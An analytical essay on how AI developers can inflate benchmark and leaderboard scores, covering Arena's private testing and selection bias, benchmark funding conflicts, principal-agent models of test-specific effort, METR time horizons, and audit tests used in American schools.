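Arena calculates the model strengths that make the recorded votes most likely, then converts them to a scale on which a 100-point lead means winning about 64% of battles. Two models that have faced the same opponents can be compared without facing each other, so a new model can get a rating from a few thousand votes.

The method is weakened by its assumptions that the kind of question stays the same over time and that battles connect all the models, directly or indirectly. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, found that Arena had almost stopped showing 205 of its 243 public models, though it officially listed only 47 as retired. In a simulation with four models, retiring one while the mix of questions was changing altered the final ranking.

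Their more serious criticism was of private testing. Arena let developers enter unreleased models under code names, see the ratings and withdraw any they did not want to publish. Between January and March 2025, Singh and colleagues asked anonymous models on the site who had made them, and traced 27 to Meta, 10 to Google and none to universities. Meta's total rose to 43 when they included Arena's separate leaderboard for questions about images. These counts are approximate because models do not always identify their developers correctly. The paper acknowledges that several of the researchers also worked for Cohere, a developer that competes on the leaderboard.

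### The best of 27

Private testing can raise a rating through luck alone. Suppose that a developer enters N variants that are all equally good. Each variant's rating differs from its true value by a random error with standard error σ, and the developer publishes only the highest. On average, that rating will be too high by

bias = e(N) × σ,

where e(N) is the average value of the largest of N random draws from a standard normal distribution. It is 0.56 for two draws, 1.54 for ten and 2.00 for 27. With a standard error of 10 points, the best of 10 variants will therefore appear about 15 points too good and the best of 27 about 20 points too good.

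A standard error of 10 points is realistic for a short test. Reaching it takes about 1,200 votes against evenly matched opponents. Singh and colleagues also entered two identical copies of one of Cohere's models. The copies received ratings of 1069 and 1052, each with a margin of error of roughly 20 points, and four other models ranked between them.

Arena replied publicly that the margins of error overlapped and that the difference was ordinary statistical noise. That is true, but a developer that sees both ratings and publishes only the higher one still benefits from the noise.

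The two sides also disagreed about the size of the effect. Singh and colleagues' paper gives inconsistent results from its simulations, with a gain of about 100 points from 10 variants in one place and about 50 points from 20 variants in another. Arena replied that the researchers had chosen the spread of the simulated ratings arbitrarily. Its own analysis put the gain at about 11 points after 50 variants and 3,000 votes. The formula gives a figure close to Arena's. With 3,000 votes the standard error is about 6 points, so the best of 50 equal variants should score about 14 points too high. Gaining 100 points from 10 variants would require ratings with a standard deviation of about 65 points, far more than chance produces with that many votes.

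A bias of 20 points corresponds to a small difference in quality, since a model with a true lead of 20 points wins only about 53% of its battles. But on a crowded leaderboard it may move a model up several places, which can matter for publicity.

Real variants are not equally good, however, and Arena argued that helping developers find their best one is a benefit. If the variants' true ratings have a standard deviation of τ, the share of the winner's advantage that is real is, on average,

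τ² / (τ² + σ²).

When τ and σ are both 10 points, the best of 27 variants appears about 28 points better than the average variant, and half of that advantage is real. More votes reduce σ, so a larger share of the advantage is real. Singh and colleagues also tested two versions of a larger Cohere model, which scored 1097 and 1059, with nine other models ranked between them. Some of that gap may have been a true difference between the versions.

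But even a real difference in ratings is only a difference in how often people prefer a model's answers on Arena. According to the conference version of *The Leaderboard Illusion*, the developer that had tested 27 variants then released one model publicly, in second place. In a statement quoted by Willison (2025), Arena said that this Llama 4 entry was customised for human preference and that Meta should have made this clearer. Arena also added the downloadable version to the leaderboard. The main problem with Llama 4's rating was therefore that it described a different model from the one Meta had given the public, and eliminating random error would not have fixed that.

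### Votes as training data

Developers also get data from Arena. When one of their models takes part in a battle, the user's question usually goes to the developer's own servers, so a developer whose models appear more often collects more questions. Singh and colleagues estimated that OpenAI received 20.4% of the data and Google 19.2%, while 83 open-weight models together received 29.7%. Private variants added to the imbalance. When Cohere went from one variant to three, its share of questions rose from 5.9% to 19.4%.

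Arena replied that open models accounted for 40.9% of its battles, not the 8.8% that it said the paper implied. Much of this dispute is about definitions, because Singh and colleagues counted fully open-source models, whose developers also share things such as their training data, separately from other open-weight models. Their estimate for the two groups together was 38.6%, close to Arena's figure. OpenAI and Google have large shares under either figure.

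Past questions are useful partly because users repeat themselves. About 7% of the questions Cohere received in December 2024 came up again in January in exactly the same words. To estimate how much a developer could gain, Singh and colleagues trained three copies of a small model on the same amount of data, of which 0%, 30% or 70% came from Arena. They then compared each copy with one of Meta's models on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult questions from Arena users, and an AI model judged the answers. The copy trained without Arena data won 23.5% of the comparisons, the one with 30% won 42.7%, and the one with 70% won 49.9%. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, they scored 66.5%, 64.4% and 65.9%, in the same order.

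The researchers described the rise from 23.5% to 49.9% as a 112% relative gain and concluded that the benefit of Arena data was highly specific to Arena. Arena objected that ArenaHard is a fixed test without human voters, so the experiment did not show such a gain on the live leaderboard. This is a fair objection to the exact number, although the researchers noted that ArenaHard results closely track Arena's rankings.

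The MMLU result is weaker evidence than it seems, because practice at answering people's questions could make a model more helpful in ways MMLU does not measure, without teaching it any more anatomy or law. A better check would use questions from people who had never visited Arena. They may well ask about different topics, since one released sample of 33,000 Arena conversations had dozens of questions about *Star Trek* but none about Chaucer.

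### What Arena changed

In its reply, Arena denied favouring large developers. It pointed out that it had published its rules on unreleased models in March 2024, and said any developer could test as many variants as its capacity allowed. But it still changed several rules. Under the policy that LMArena (2025) published on May 27, if a developer had tested more than 10 variants in parallel, the released model's rating remained "provisional" until the model had received 2,000 new votes. Arena also promised to publish a list of retired models and release all the votes behind the leaderboard.

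New votes reduce the bias because the developer could not use them to choose the variant. If a rating is 20 points too high after 1,200 votes, adding 2,000 new votes reduces the expected error to about 7.5 points. The expected error falls to zero if Arena discards the old votes.

Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), the policy as of April 30, also addresses the problem that Llama 4 exposed. When Arena lists a model before its public release, the developer must confirm in writing that the listed and public versions are identical. If they differ, Arena removes the model until it can test the public version. Singh and colleagues had asked for more, including a limit of perhaps three private variants per developer and publication of every variant's score, but Arena has adopted neither. Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, a later version of the policy,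 still allows developers to test multiple variants and receive the results privately, but it now treats the rating of any model that began as an anonymous entry as preliminary until enough new votes arrive.

### Who pays for the tests

Private testing has become a business for Arena. It began selling evaluations to AI developers and other companies in September 2025, and *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (Constantin, 2026) reports that these sales had reached an annual rate of $100 million by June 2026. According to the research firm Sacra, customers pay by the number of battles, votes and questions they use. A developer can therefore buy a large, fairly precise test of several unreleased variants, which helps it choose the one people like best. In October, *AI Evaluation Platform Arena Raised a $200 Million Series B* (HedgeCo.Net, 2026) put Arena's valuation at $3.1 billion.

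Arena now sells services to the companies it ranks. Sacra's *Perception of Bias From Paid Campaigns* warns that even the appearance of influence could damage public trust in the leaderboard. There is no evidence that a developer has paid for a higher rating, and Arena has a strong commercial reason not to sell one, since its paid tests would lose much of their value if nobody trusted its rankings. The subtler danger is that Arena could favour its best customers when deciding things such as how many variants to test at once or how much data to share. Sacra's *Design Arena conflict of interest* describes the same tension at Design Arena, a separate company whose main paying customers are also the developers it ranks.

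Developers can also pay for a benchmark directly. In December 2024, OpenAI announced its o3 model with a record score on FrontierMath, a set of very difficult problems that the research group Epoch AI had commissioned from mathematicians. Branford and Kraft recount that OpenAI had funded the benchmark and that the two organisations had agreed to keep this secret until o3's release. OpenAI had made only a verbal promise not to train on the problems.

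Branford and Kraft consider the arrangement incompatible with trustworthy evaluation. The secrecy is hard to defend, because readers of the o3 announcement could not take the funding into account. But Branford and Kraft present no evidence that OpenAI broke its promise, and the funding alone does not show that o3's score was too high. Hard problems written by professional mathematicians are expensive, and AI developers have the money to fund them and a use for the results. A written agreement and a set of problems that OpenAI could not see would have made the score much easier to trust.

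AI companies also design many of the tests. Baack and colleagues found that 43.9% of authors of benchmarks highlighted by developers in 2025 came from industry and 39.0% from universities. Among benchmarks that were new that year and that Western developers highlighted, the industry share was 64.5%. Industry authors know a lot about what current models cannot do, but they also help decide which improvements will count as progress.

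Companies that sell training data can also profit from benchmarks. Cai described a business model in which a supplier hires experts to write tasks, keeps the ones current models fail, and publishes them as a difficult new benchmark. The supplier then sells developers data that will improve their scores on that benchmark. Sacra's *Neutrality Built Into Arena's Model* names Surge AI and Mercor as companies whose public benchmarks help them sell research, data or evaluation services, though it does not accuse either of using this scheme.

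The data could still be valuable if the tasks resemble real work. But tasks chosen because models fail them are not necessarily important, and the supplier profits from a higher score whether or not they are. To find out whether the data made the model more capable or only raised its score, a developer has to test the trained model on tasks that the supplier did not write.

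## When scores are rewarded, does capability rise too?

A developer that earns money from benchmark scores can respond by building a better model, preparing for the test, or both. Economists have studied the same problem in jobs where an employer can measure only part of the work. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) uses the example of teachers whose pay depends on their pupils' test scores. Supporters of such schemes expected teachers to work harder, while critics expected them to drill the basic skills on the test and neglect curiosity, creative thinking and good writing.

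### Paying for one task out of two

In Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, an employer benefits from two kinds of effort, t₁ and t₂, but can measure only t₁. The employer pays a fixed wage plus α for each unit of measured output. The worker bears a personal cost C(t₁, t₂) and increases t₁ until the cost of one more unit equals α.

What happens to the other task depends on C. If an hour of drilling leaves a teacher with less energy for class discussion, the two efforts are substitutes, and a larger α reduces t₂. If preparing a grammar lesson makes essay writing easier to teach, they are complements, and a larger α increases t₂. When the employer can measure t₁ exactly, the best reward is

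α = B₁ − B₂ × C₁₂ / C₂₂.

B₁ and B₂ are what a little more effort on the measured and unmeasured tasks, respectively, is worth to the employer. C₁₂ is how much effort on one task raises the cost of further effort on the other, and C₂₂ is how much effort on the unmeasured task raises the cost of further effort on that same task. If both tasks are worth 1 and C₁₂/C₂₂ is 0.5, the employer should pay 0.5 for the measured task. If the ratio is −0.5, the employer should pay 1.5.

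Holmstrom and Milgrom described an extreme case in which the best bonus is zero. A homeowner can check whether a builder finishes on time but cannot measure courtesy or attention to detail. If the job is worthless without that attention, and the builder can shift effort freely between finishing on time and attending to detail, the homeowner does better to pay a fixed fee than to offer any bonus for punctuality, provided the builder is willing to do some work without a bonus.

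Nobody can put AI developers on a fixed fee, because investors and customers decide separately what to pay for. But developers, like the builder, have reasons to do good work even where no test measures it. A customer may not come back if a model fails at real tasks, whatever its score.

Teaching the answers, as Campbell's contractors in Texarkana did, is a different kind of distortion from drilling basic skills, because it raises pupils' marks without improving even those skills.

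### A developer facing a weighted benchmark

Haupt, Hartenstein and colleagues (2026), in *Welfare, Improvability, and Variance*, adapted the model to AI benchmarks. A benchmark designer takes the employer's place and decides how much each test item counts towards the total score. An AI developer then chooses how much effort to put into activities such as pretraining on general text, fine-tuning on worked examples, and reinforcement learning. Its best choice is

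a = C⁻¹Aᵀv.

The symbol a stands for a list of efforts, one for each activity. A is a table showing how many points a unit of each activity adds to each item, and Aᵀ is the same table with its rows and columns swapped. C is a table of costs that replaces the cost function of the 1991 model, and C⁻¹ is the inverse of C. The developer's total cost is ½aᵀCa, so each extra unit of an activity costs more than the last. The list of weights that the designer gives to the items is v.

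Multiplying Aᵀ by v gives the points that a unit of each activity adds to the total score. Multiplying by C⁻¹ then reduces the effort that goes into expensive activities. If fine-tuning and pretraining both add 2 points per unit but pretraining costs four times as much, the developer will do four times as much fine-tuning as pretraining. The formula does not include how much anyone values the items, so their value affects the developer only if the designer has built it into the weights.

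For a benchmark with a single item, Haupt and colleagues' best weight is

v = w × m / (m + rs),

where w is the item's value to society, m is how strongly the result responds to the reward, s is the variance of the noise in the result, and r is how much the developer dislikes risk. If m is 4 and rs is 1, the weight should be 80% of the item's value. If m is 1 and rs is 4, it should be 20%. So items deserve weight if they represent something valuable, if developers can improve on them at reasonable cost, and if real improvement reliably produces a better result. With many items, the calculation also takes account of activities that improve several of them at once.

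This model gives no weight to an item on which no developer can improve their score, because rewarding it would not change what anyone does. That makes sense for a designer who wants to steer effort, but one who wants to measure progress might keep the item in case a future AI system solves it.

Haupt and colleagues then estimated value, cost and noise separately for items in OLMES, a standard collection of tests for language models that includes MMLU. They based value on a survey that asked 1,500 workers which tasks they wanted AI to automate or help with. By this measure, every mathematics item was worse than at least one general-knowledge item on both counts. The researchers acknowledge that workers' preferences leave out those of students, scientists and consumers, among others, so the result does little to justify dropping mathematics.

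According to the cost estimates, fine-tuning was the cheapest way to improve about half of the items, and pretraining was the cheapest for only 14%. Items in the pretraining group typically cost 29 times as much to improve as those in the fine-tuning group. A benchmark that weights all items equally will therefore tend to draw effort towards the items that respond to fine-tuning.

Some of those easy gains may not reflect new knowledge. The fine-tuning examples were all mathematics problems, yet a question about theories of public relations was easier to improve than roughly nine-tenths of the items. Mathematics problems are unlikely to have taught the model about public relations, so it may have learned something about answering questions in the expected form. The experiment used models with 4 billion parameters, far smaller than the leading commercial ones, so the exact figures would not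 carry over.

The theory cannot distinguish a gain of this sort from real learning, because it calculates society's benefit from the results on the items, and a memorised answer counts for as much as an understood one. *Leaderboard Incentives* (Chen, Zhang and Hardt, 2026) starts from the opposite assumption. In its setup, each developer has a model of unknown underlying quality and can raise that model's observed score by spending on improvements specific to the benchmark.

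### A stylised example

The arithmetic is easiest to see in an invented example with only two kinds of effort. General effort, x, adds one point per unit to both score and capability. Test-specific effort, y, adds g points per unit to the score and nothing to capability. If the developer receives p for each point of score, it chooses x and y to maximise

p(x + gy) − ½x² − ½y².

One more unit of general effort earns p and costs x, so the developer stops at x = p. One more unit of test-specific effort earns gp and costs y, so it stops at y = gp. (This is Haupt and colleagues' formula with one item and two activities.) The score rises by p(1 + g²) and capability by p, which means capability's share of the score gain is

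1 / (1 + g²).

This version assumes that test preparation takes no resources away from general work. In practice, both may need the same engineers and chips. Adding ½xy to the cost makes each kind of effort more expensive when the developer does more of the other. The table shows both versions.

| g | Score gain | Capability gain | Capability's share | Score gain if efforts compete | Capability gain if efforts compete |
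|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.25p | p | 80% | p | p |
| 1 | 2p | p | 50% | 1.33p | 0.67p |
| 2 | 5p | p | 20% | 4p | 0 |

When general effort and gaming do not compete, capability rises by p however easy the test is to game, and the only harm is that the score exaggerates the improvement. When they do compete and g is 1, the developer puts 0.67p into each, and capability rises by a third less than it would if only general effort were possible. When g is 2, the developer stops general effort altogether.

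Test preparation could also make general work easier. A team that builds an automatic grader to practise for SWE-bench Verified may find it useful for training on other code. If the extra cost term is −½xy instead, both efforts rise to 2p at g = 1, and capability gains twice as much as it would from general effort alone.

Higher stakes do not change capability's share of the score gain in this example, because doubling p doubles the gains in both score and capability. The gap between them, g²p, also doubles, so Campbell was right that pressure adds distortion.

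Capability's share would rise if customers also paid for capability itself. In the version without competing efforts, paying another p for each point of capability doubles general effort to 2p and leaves test-specific effort unchanged. At g = 1, capability's share then rises from a half to two-thirds.

### How an inflated score can finance real progress

Suppose that a good result makes investors more generous, so that the next round's p is 0.8 times the last score gain. Suppose also that the efforts do not compete, as in the earlier version. If g is 1 and p starts at 1, the score rises by 2 points in the first round and capability by 1. The next p is then 1.6, which gives gains of 3.2 and 1.6. Both gains keep growing by a factor of 1.6 each round.

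Suppose that investors could see capability and set the next p to 0.8 times the capability gain. The capability gains would shrink to 0.8, then 0.64, and so on, and their total would never exceed 5 points. The developer with the inflated score passes 5 points of real capability in its third round. Half of its score gain is still test-specific, but the money the score attracts also pays for general work.

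This makes a test that is easy to game look beneficial. At g = 2, both gains would quadruple each round. This odd result depends on several assumptions, most importantly that investors take scores at face value. If they knew that g was 1 and counted only half of each score gain, funding would follow capability and the gains would shrink. For the gains to keep growing, investors must count more than 62.5% of each point.

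Investment attracted by a high score raises a developer's capability only if money is what limits its progress. That may not be true of a developer with Anthropic's cash reserves, but a smaller one that can't afford its next training run could benefit a great deal from an inflated score. The effect on overall capability also depends on where the money would otherwise have gone. If a misleading score diverts it from a developer with a better model, overall capability could fall even as the developer that receives the money improves.

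The example also has no maximum score, and the developer starts each round with the same easy ways to gain points. In practice, a developer that has already fixed the obvious weaknesses must work harder for the next point.

If the efforts compete, the case for inflated scores is much weaker. At g = 1 the gains grow only 1.07-fold a round, from a lower starting point. At g = 2 the score gains grow 3.2-fold while capability does not improve.

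g is also unlikely to stay constant. It may rise as developers learn a benchmark's format, buy data that resembles the benchmark or accidentally train on its questions. The next table shows the results if g doubles each round and p, as before, starts at 1 and follows the last score gain.

| Round | g | Score gain | Capability gain | Score gain if efforts compete | Capability gain if efforts compete |
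|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 1.25 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 1 | 2.00 | 1.00 | 1.07 | 0.53 |
| 3 | 2 | 8.00 | 1.60 | 3.41 | 0 |

Scores accelerate in both versions. Capability also accelerates in one of them, though far less, and stops rising in the other. But g could also fall if developers run out of tricks or the organisers fix the grading program. The size of g has to be measured in training experiments, because theory can't determine it.

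### Specialisation without leaked questions

Test-specific effort in the example is useless outside the test, like the memorised answers in Texarkana. Truong, Wang and colleagues studied something closer to drilling in *Strategic Evaluation*, a paper for the 2026 NeurIPS conference. A developer that has never seen the test questions may still know that a benchmark consists of multiple-choice questions in English. It can then concentrate on such questions and neglect other languages and longer tasks. They write that this kind of specialisation "persists even with perfect contamination controls".

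The model would do just as well on new questions of the same kind, so testing it on them would not reveal a problem. Whether its gain counts as test-specific depends on what the benchmark is meant to measure. The score may accurately reflect how well the model answers English multiple-choice questions but be a poor measure of how useful it would be to a nurse in Brazil.

Truong and colleagues prove that if an evaluator does not know every task that matters, no fixed, published set of tasks can guarantee that developers build the best model for society. For any published set, they take a model that is not the best on it and suppose that this model is far ahead of the others on an untested task that is important to society. That model is then the best overall, but the developer has no reason to build it. The proof shows that such a case is always possible, not that it is common or that the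 loss is usually large.

They propose drawing the test tasks at random and keeping them hidden. A developer that does not know which tasks will be drawn has to prepare for everything it thinks might be on the test. If it overestimates what the evaluator knows, it may even prepare for tasks the evaluator has never thought of. The protection weakens as the test is repeated, because the developer learns from each round what the evaluator tends to ask. In one version of the model, the upper limit on the harm reaches half its maximum once the developer has seen as many test tasks as there are tasks in the whole field.

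The researchers illustrated this with a simulation based on 48 AI models' answers to MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. They extracted eight underlying skills from the answers and let the evaluator test only four. When the simulated developer knew the test in advance, it specialised in the tested skills, and publishing more tasks did not help. When it faced a random test, knew about all eight skills and had enough data, it came close to the best possible result.

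The simulated developer had a fixed amount of skill to distribute, so it could improve at one thing only by getting worse at another. This is an extreme form of the competing efforts in the worked example. The trade-off is often weaker in real training, since general training can improve many skills at once. The simulation therefore probably exaggerates how much a narrow test holds back other skills.

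### Competing for first place

So far we have considered each developer in isolation, but rewards often depend on rank. Haupt and colleagues extended their model to two equal developers competing for a prize. Each still chooses the same mix of activities as it would alone, and the difference between the winner's and loser's rewards determines how much effort they make. But in their model society uses only the winner's AI system, so the loser's effort is wasted.

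Competing developers may also never settle on how much to invest. *Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards* (Raman, Fang and Chen, 2026) gives an example with two developers and one skill, which improves at a constant rate with investment. If a small lead is enough to win most comparisons, no levels of investment are stable. When the developers are level, each gains by investing a little more, and when one is ahead and the other has given up, the one behind gains by overtaking it. A stable outcome can become possible if returns to investment diminish strongly enough.

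When a leaderboard scores several skills, competition can make developers' models more alike or more different, even if the same weights apply to everyone. If two developers can improve each skill at the same cost, they can end up with similar models. If one finds mathematics much cheaper to improve and the other finds writing cheaper, each may specialise.

Raman and colleagues looked for these patterns in Arena's ratings of 422 models from March 2024 to September 2026. They used eight categories of question, including programming, mathematics and creative writing. Developers improved more in categories where they were further behind. For each 10 points by which a developer trailed the best rival in a category, its next leading model gained 4.8 points more than it otherwise would have. Random error can create a false pattern like this, because a rating that is too low by chance makes both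 the gap and the later improvement look larger. The researchers corrected for this, and a separate check on Arena votes suggested that random error could explain only a small part of the effect.

The gap between the top model and the tenth also fell by 53% between July 2024 and September 2026, and the gap between the top model and the fiftieth fell by 66%. Even so, in 29 of 104 combinations of developer and category, the developer was consistently stronger or weaker than its overall rating would suggest. Cohere, for example, did unusually well at creative writing. Ratings from successive quarters are not fully independent, since one model can remain a developer's best for months, so this count is weaker evidence of lasting differences than it seems.

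Raman and colleagues say their data do not show that leaderboards caused any of this. Techniques spread between companies anyway, and a weak area is often the easiest to improve. The ratings also cannot separate capability from skill at pleasing Arena's voters.

Sales provide a partial check on whether capability rose with scores. The researchers found that use on OpenRouter spread more evenly across developers as the ratings converged. Between January 2025 and August 2026, the effective number of developers, a measure that gives more weight to those with large shares, rose 2.7-fold. Customers evidently found more developers' models worth using, which would be surprising if the followers had improved only on the leaderboard, though low prices may explain some of the change.

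### Benchmarks that wear out

A benchmark can also become less informative while developers compete on it. Esposito and Zhang (2026), in *The Benchmark Ceiling*, write the score as

score = quality + bias + noise / validity.

Bias is anything that systematically separates score from quality, including contamination and test-specific optimisation. Validity depends on how well the test items distinguish between the best models. An item does this best when it is close to the limit of what those models can do, and less well once developers have trained on it. As models improve, only the hardest items remain useful. Esposito and Zhang argue that these are increasingly expensive because few experts can write them.

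They also expect private companies to spend too little on good benchmarks. A company that builds one pays the full cost, while regulators, customers and competitors get much of the benefit. Developers have a reason to push for benchmark items that favour their own strengths.

Their main result is that scores become noisier as a benchmark loses validity. Noise can lower a score as well as raise it, so a noisy score is not necessarily inflated. Inflation belongs in the bias term, and they do not work out how that term changes over time. They divide a developer's effort between genuine quality and benchmark-specific work, as in the stylised example, but do not solve for the split.

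Still, g could plausibly rise as a benchmark ages. Once a model has solved the easy items, further general training may add few points, but published answers remain just as easy to memorise. Esposito and Zhang point out that hard items are less likely to leak, because specialists often write them under controlled conditions. That would help a privately written test but not SWE-bench Verified, whose easy and hard tasks come from the same public website.

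Their evidence that the necessary expertise is scarce comes from pay records at micro1, a company that recruits professionals to train and evaluate AI systems. The data cover more than 1,000 people in law, medicine, engineering and finance. All four groups earned more per hour on these tasks than in their main jobs, and the premium was about 28 percentage points higher for the hardest quarter of tasks than for the easiest.

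Esposito and Zhang's paper also appears on micro1's website, which lists Esposito as the company's chief economist. Because micro1 supplies expert evaluators, it has an interest in the conclusion that AI needs more of them. This interest does not affect the algebra, but it is a reason to want pay data from other companies. Harder work pays better in many professions, and the records do not show whether the better-paid experts wrote test items that distinguished more accurately between AI models.

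## What would show that capability rises as fast as scores?

Comparing how fast scores and capability rise requires a unit for both, and benchmark scores have no obvious one. A model that improves from 50% to 55% on a benchmark gains as many percentage points as one that improves from 90% to 95%, but the first removes a tenth of its errors and the second removes half.

### The unit can change the answer

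One alternative to percentages is log-odds. If a model solves a share p of the tasks, its log-odds are

ln(p / (1 − p)),

the natural logarithm of its successes divided by its failures. The table compares the two 5-point gains in several units. The last row imagines a job with ten steps, all of which must succeed, and assumes that success on one step does not affect the next.

| Measure | From 50% to 55% | From 90% to 95% |
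|---|---|---|
| Percentage points | 5 | 5 |
| Share of errors removed | 10% | 50% |
| Increase in log-odds | 0.20 | 0.75 |
| Chance of completing all ten steps | 0.1% → 0.3% | 35% → 60% |

Capability can also be measured by its economic value, but the dollar value of a benchmark point depends on the customer. A customer who needs the whole job done would hardly notice an improvement from 50% to 55% but might pay a lot for one from 90% to 95%. Someone who uses a model to suggest slogans, and can easily throw the bad ones away, might value the two improvements about equally.

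The choice of unit can reverse the result. Suppose a model's score rises from 50% to 70% on a benchmark its developer has worked on, and from 85% to 95% on another test of the same skill that the developer has ignored. In percentage points, the score on the ignored test rose half as much as the benchmark score. In log-odds, it rose by 1.21 and the benchmark score by only 0.85, so capability seems to have risen faster than the benchmark score.

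One reason to prefer log-odds here comes from item-response theory, the statistical method behind many school exams. In its simplest version, the log-odds of solving a task equal the test-taker's ability minus the task's difficulty, so the same improvement in ability adds the same amount to the log-odds on easy and hard tasks. But this assumes that every task separates strong test-takers from weak ones equally well, and a benchmark that mixes easy and hard tasks follows the rule only roughly.

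Epoch AI's Capabilities Index extends the idea to many benchmarks by estimating models' abilities and benchmarks' difficulties together. The index has no natural zero, so a model with 150 points is not 50% more capable than one with 100, but the number of points the best models gain per month is still meaningful. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises an estimate that capabilities are now advancing about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range from 1.3 to 3 times. The estimate draws on this index and depends on each point representing the same gain in capability. If points are easier to gain at the top of the scale, there has been less acceleration than the index suggests.

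### METR's time horizon

The estimate that Mowshowitz summarises came from METR, a non-profit in Berkeley that evaluates AI systems. METR is best known for measuring AI progress by the time a person needs to do a task.

Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, describe the method. The version that METR used until May 2026 had 228 software tasks, such as writing a function or training a classifier. METR recruited professionals to attempt each one, typically about four times, and averaged the times of the successful attempts. For 29% of the tasks it could not get usable times and relied on an expert's figure. It then ran each AI system on every task several times and fitted a curve to the results:

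ln(p / (1 − p)) = α − β log₂ t.

Here p is the chance that the system succeeds at a task that takes a person t minutes. α is the system's general level, and β is how quickly its success falls as tasks get longer. The 50% time horizon, the value of t at which p is one half, equals 2^(α/β).

The horizon measures the difficulty of tasks, not how long AI systems take to finish them. AI systems are usually several times faster than people. A system's chance of success also varies between tasks of that length, rather than being 50% on each. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, GPT-5 had a horizon of 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks of roughly that length, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

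The formula also relates the horizon to log-odds. Doubling a system's horizon adds 1 to α/β, so if all systems have the same β, it adds β to the system's log-odds on every task. A horizon that doubles every four months therefore grows exponentially in hours, but the same progress measured in log-odds is a steady rise of β every four months.

Nguyen and Fithian doubt that multiplying the time horizon by a given factor always represents the same amount of progress. When they let difficulty vary more freely with the time a task takes humans, they found that 30-minute tasks were hardly more difficult for AI than 2-minute ones. So going from a horizon of 3 minutes to 30 minutes is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

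*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's measurements on November 20. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this time horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months. In January, METR (2026) had put the long-run doubling time at 196.5 days, or about 6.5 months. The update added much longer and more open-ended tasks, which may explain some of the difference.

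Models did worse on work that required judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations and that its staff found none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. A single time horizon for software tasks does not show these differences.

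Any one model's horizon is very uncertain. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The interval is wide because Opus 4.6 could do most of METR's tasks, and few were long enough to show where it would fail. METR later warned that it could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours with those tasks.

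METR's trend in time horizons is more reliable than its estimates of individual horizons. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reanalysed the data to allow for errors in the human completion times. No version of the analysis changed the doubling time by more than 10%. A systematic error as large as the difference between individual workers would make every horizon 2.3 times longer or shorter, but it would not change the growth rate.

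*(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* fitted four growth curves to METR's earlier data. The curves fit that data about equally well, but their forecasts of the trend differed widely.

METR's time horizon is still a benchmark score, expressed as a length of time. A developer that trained its model on METR's tasks would lengthen the horizon without necessarily making the model better at other software work.

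### One score, two explanations

Whatever the unit,

score gain = capability gain + test-specific gain.

Suppose a model's score rises by 10 points. All 10 may come from greater capability, or 4 may come from greater capability and 6 from improvement specific to that test. The published scores would be the same in both cases. Using 50,000 tasks instead of 500 would measure the total gain more precisely, but wouldn't show how much came from each source. Economists and statisticians call this an identification problem, because several explanations fit the data equally well however much data there is.

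A second benchmark can show whether capability has risen as fast as scores, but only if developers have not optimised for it too. Benchmarks A and B in the next table test the same skill.

| Situation | Capability gain | Test-specific gain on A | Test-specific gain on B | Rise in A | Rise in B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No test preparation | 10 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Preparation for A only | 4 | 6 | 0 | 10 | 4 |
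| Some preparation for B too | 4 | 6 | 3 | 10 | 7 |
| Equal preparation for both | 4 | 6 | 6 | 10 | 10 |

If the developer ignored B, the difference between the two rises equals the test-specific gain on A. If it prepared equally for both, the difference is the same as if it had prepared for neither. Preparation for B need not be deliberate, since practice for one benchmark is likely to help with another when both consist of repairs to popular Python projects.

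The 10-point gain on A may also be entirely real even if B rises by only 4 points, because B may measure a slightly different skill. One way to check is to look at how scores on the two benchmarks moved before anyone had a reason to optimise for A. If they rose together then and separated once A became important, a difference in content is a less likely explanation. It is still possible, though, because the kind of progress may have changed. For example, reasoning models improved much more at mathematics than at trivia, without help from leaked questions.

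METR's tasks allow a small comparison of this type, since about 15% of them are public and the rest are private. In a March note, METR (2026) found that most models had similar 50% horizons with and without the public tasks. The exception was Opus 4.6, whose horizon fell by 40% without them. If the horizon doubles every four months, that drop amounts to about three months of progress. METR traced the difference to high scores on one group of machine-learning tasks and thought they were legitimate, so the public tasks may just suit that model.

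### Audit tests in American schools

Education researchers faced the same problem in the 1990s, when several American states began to reward or punish schools according to pupils' results on state tests. Scores rose quickly. To find out how much more the pupils had learned, the researchers compared these gains with gains on an audit test, a second test of the same ability that carries no reward.

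The usual audit was the National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP), which the federal government gives to a sample of pupils across the country. It suits the purpose because each pupil answers only some of the questions, someone other than the class teacher runs the session, and no school receives a score, so teachers have little to gain from preparing pupils for it.

In *What Do Test Scores in Texas Tell Us?*, Klein, Hamilton and colleagues (2000) used NAEP to check scores on the Texas Assessment of Academic Skills (TAAS). Texan pupils had to pass TAAS to graduate from high school, and the results affected teachers' evaluations and sometimes their pay. Teachers gave the test to their own pupils. The state published the questions afterwards, and the next year's test looked much the same.

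The researchers measured gains in effect sizes, meaning the change in the average score divided by the standard deviation of pupils' scores. They avoided the pass rate because the pass mark might be harder to reach on one test than on the other, and because the pass rate does not reflect progress among pupils well above or below the mark.

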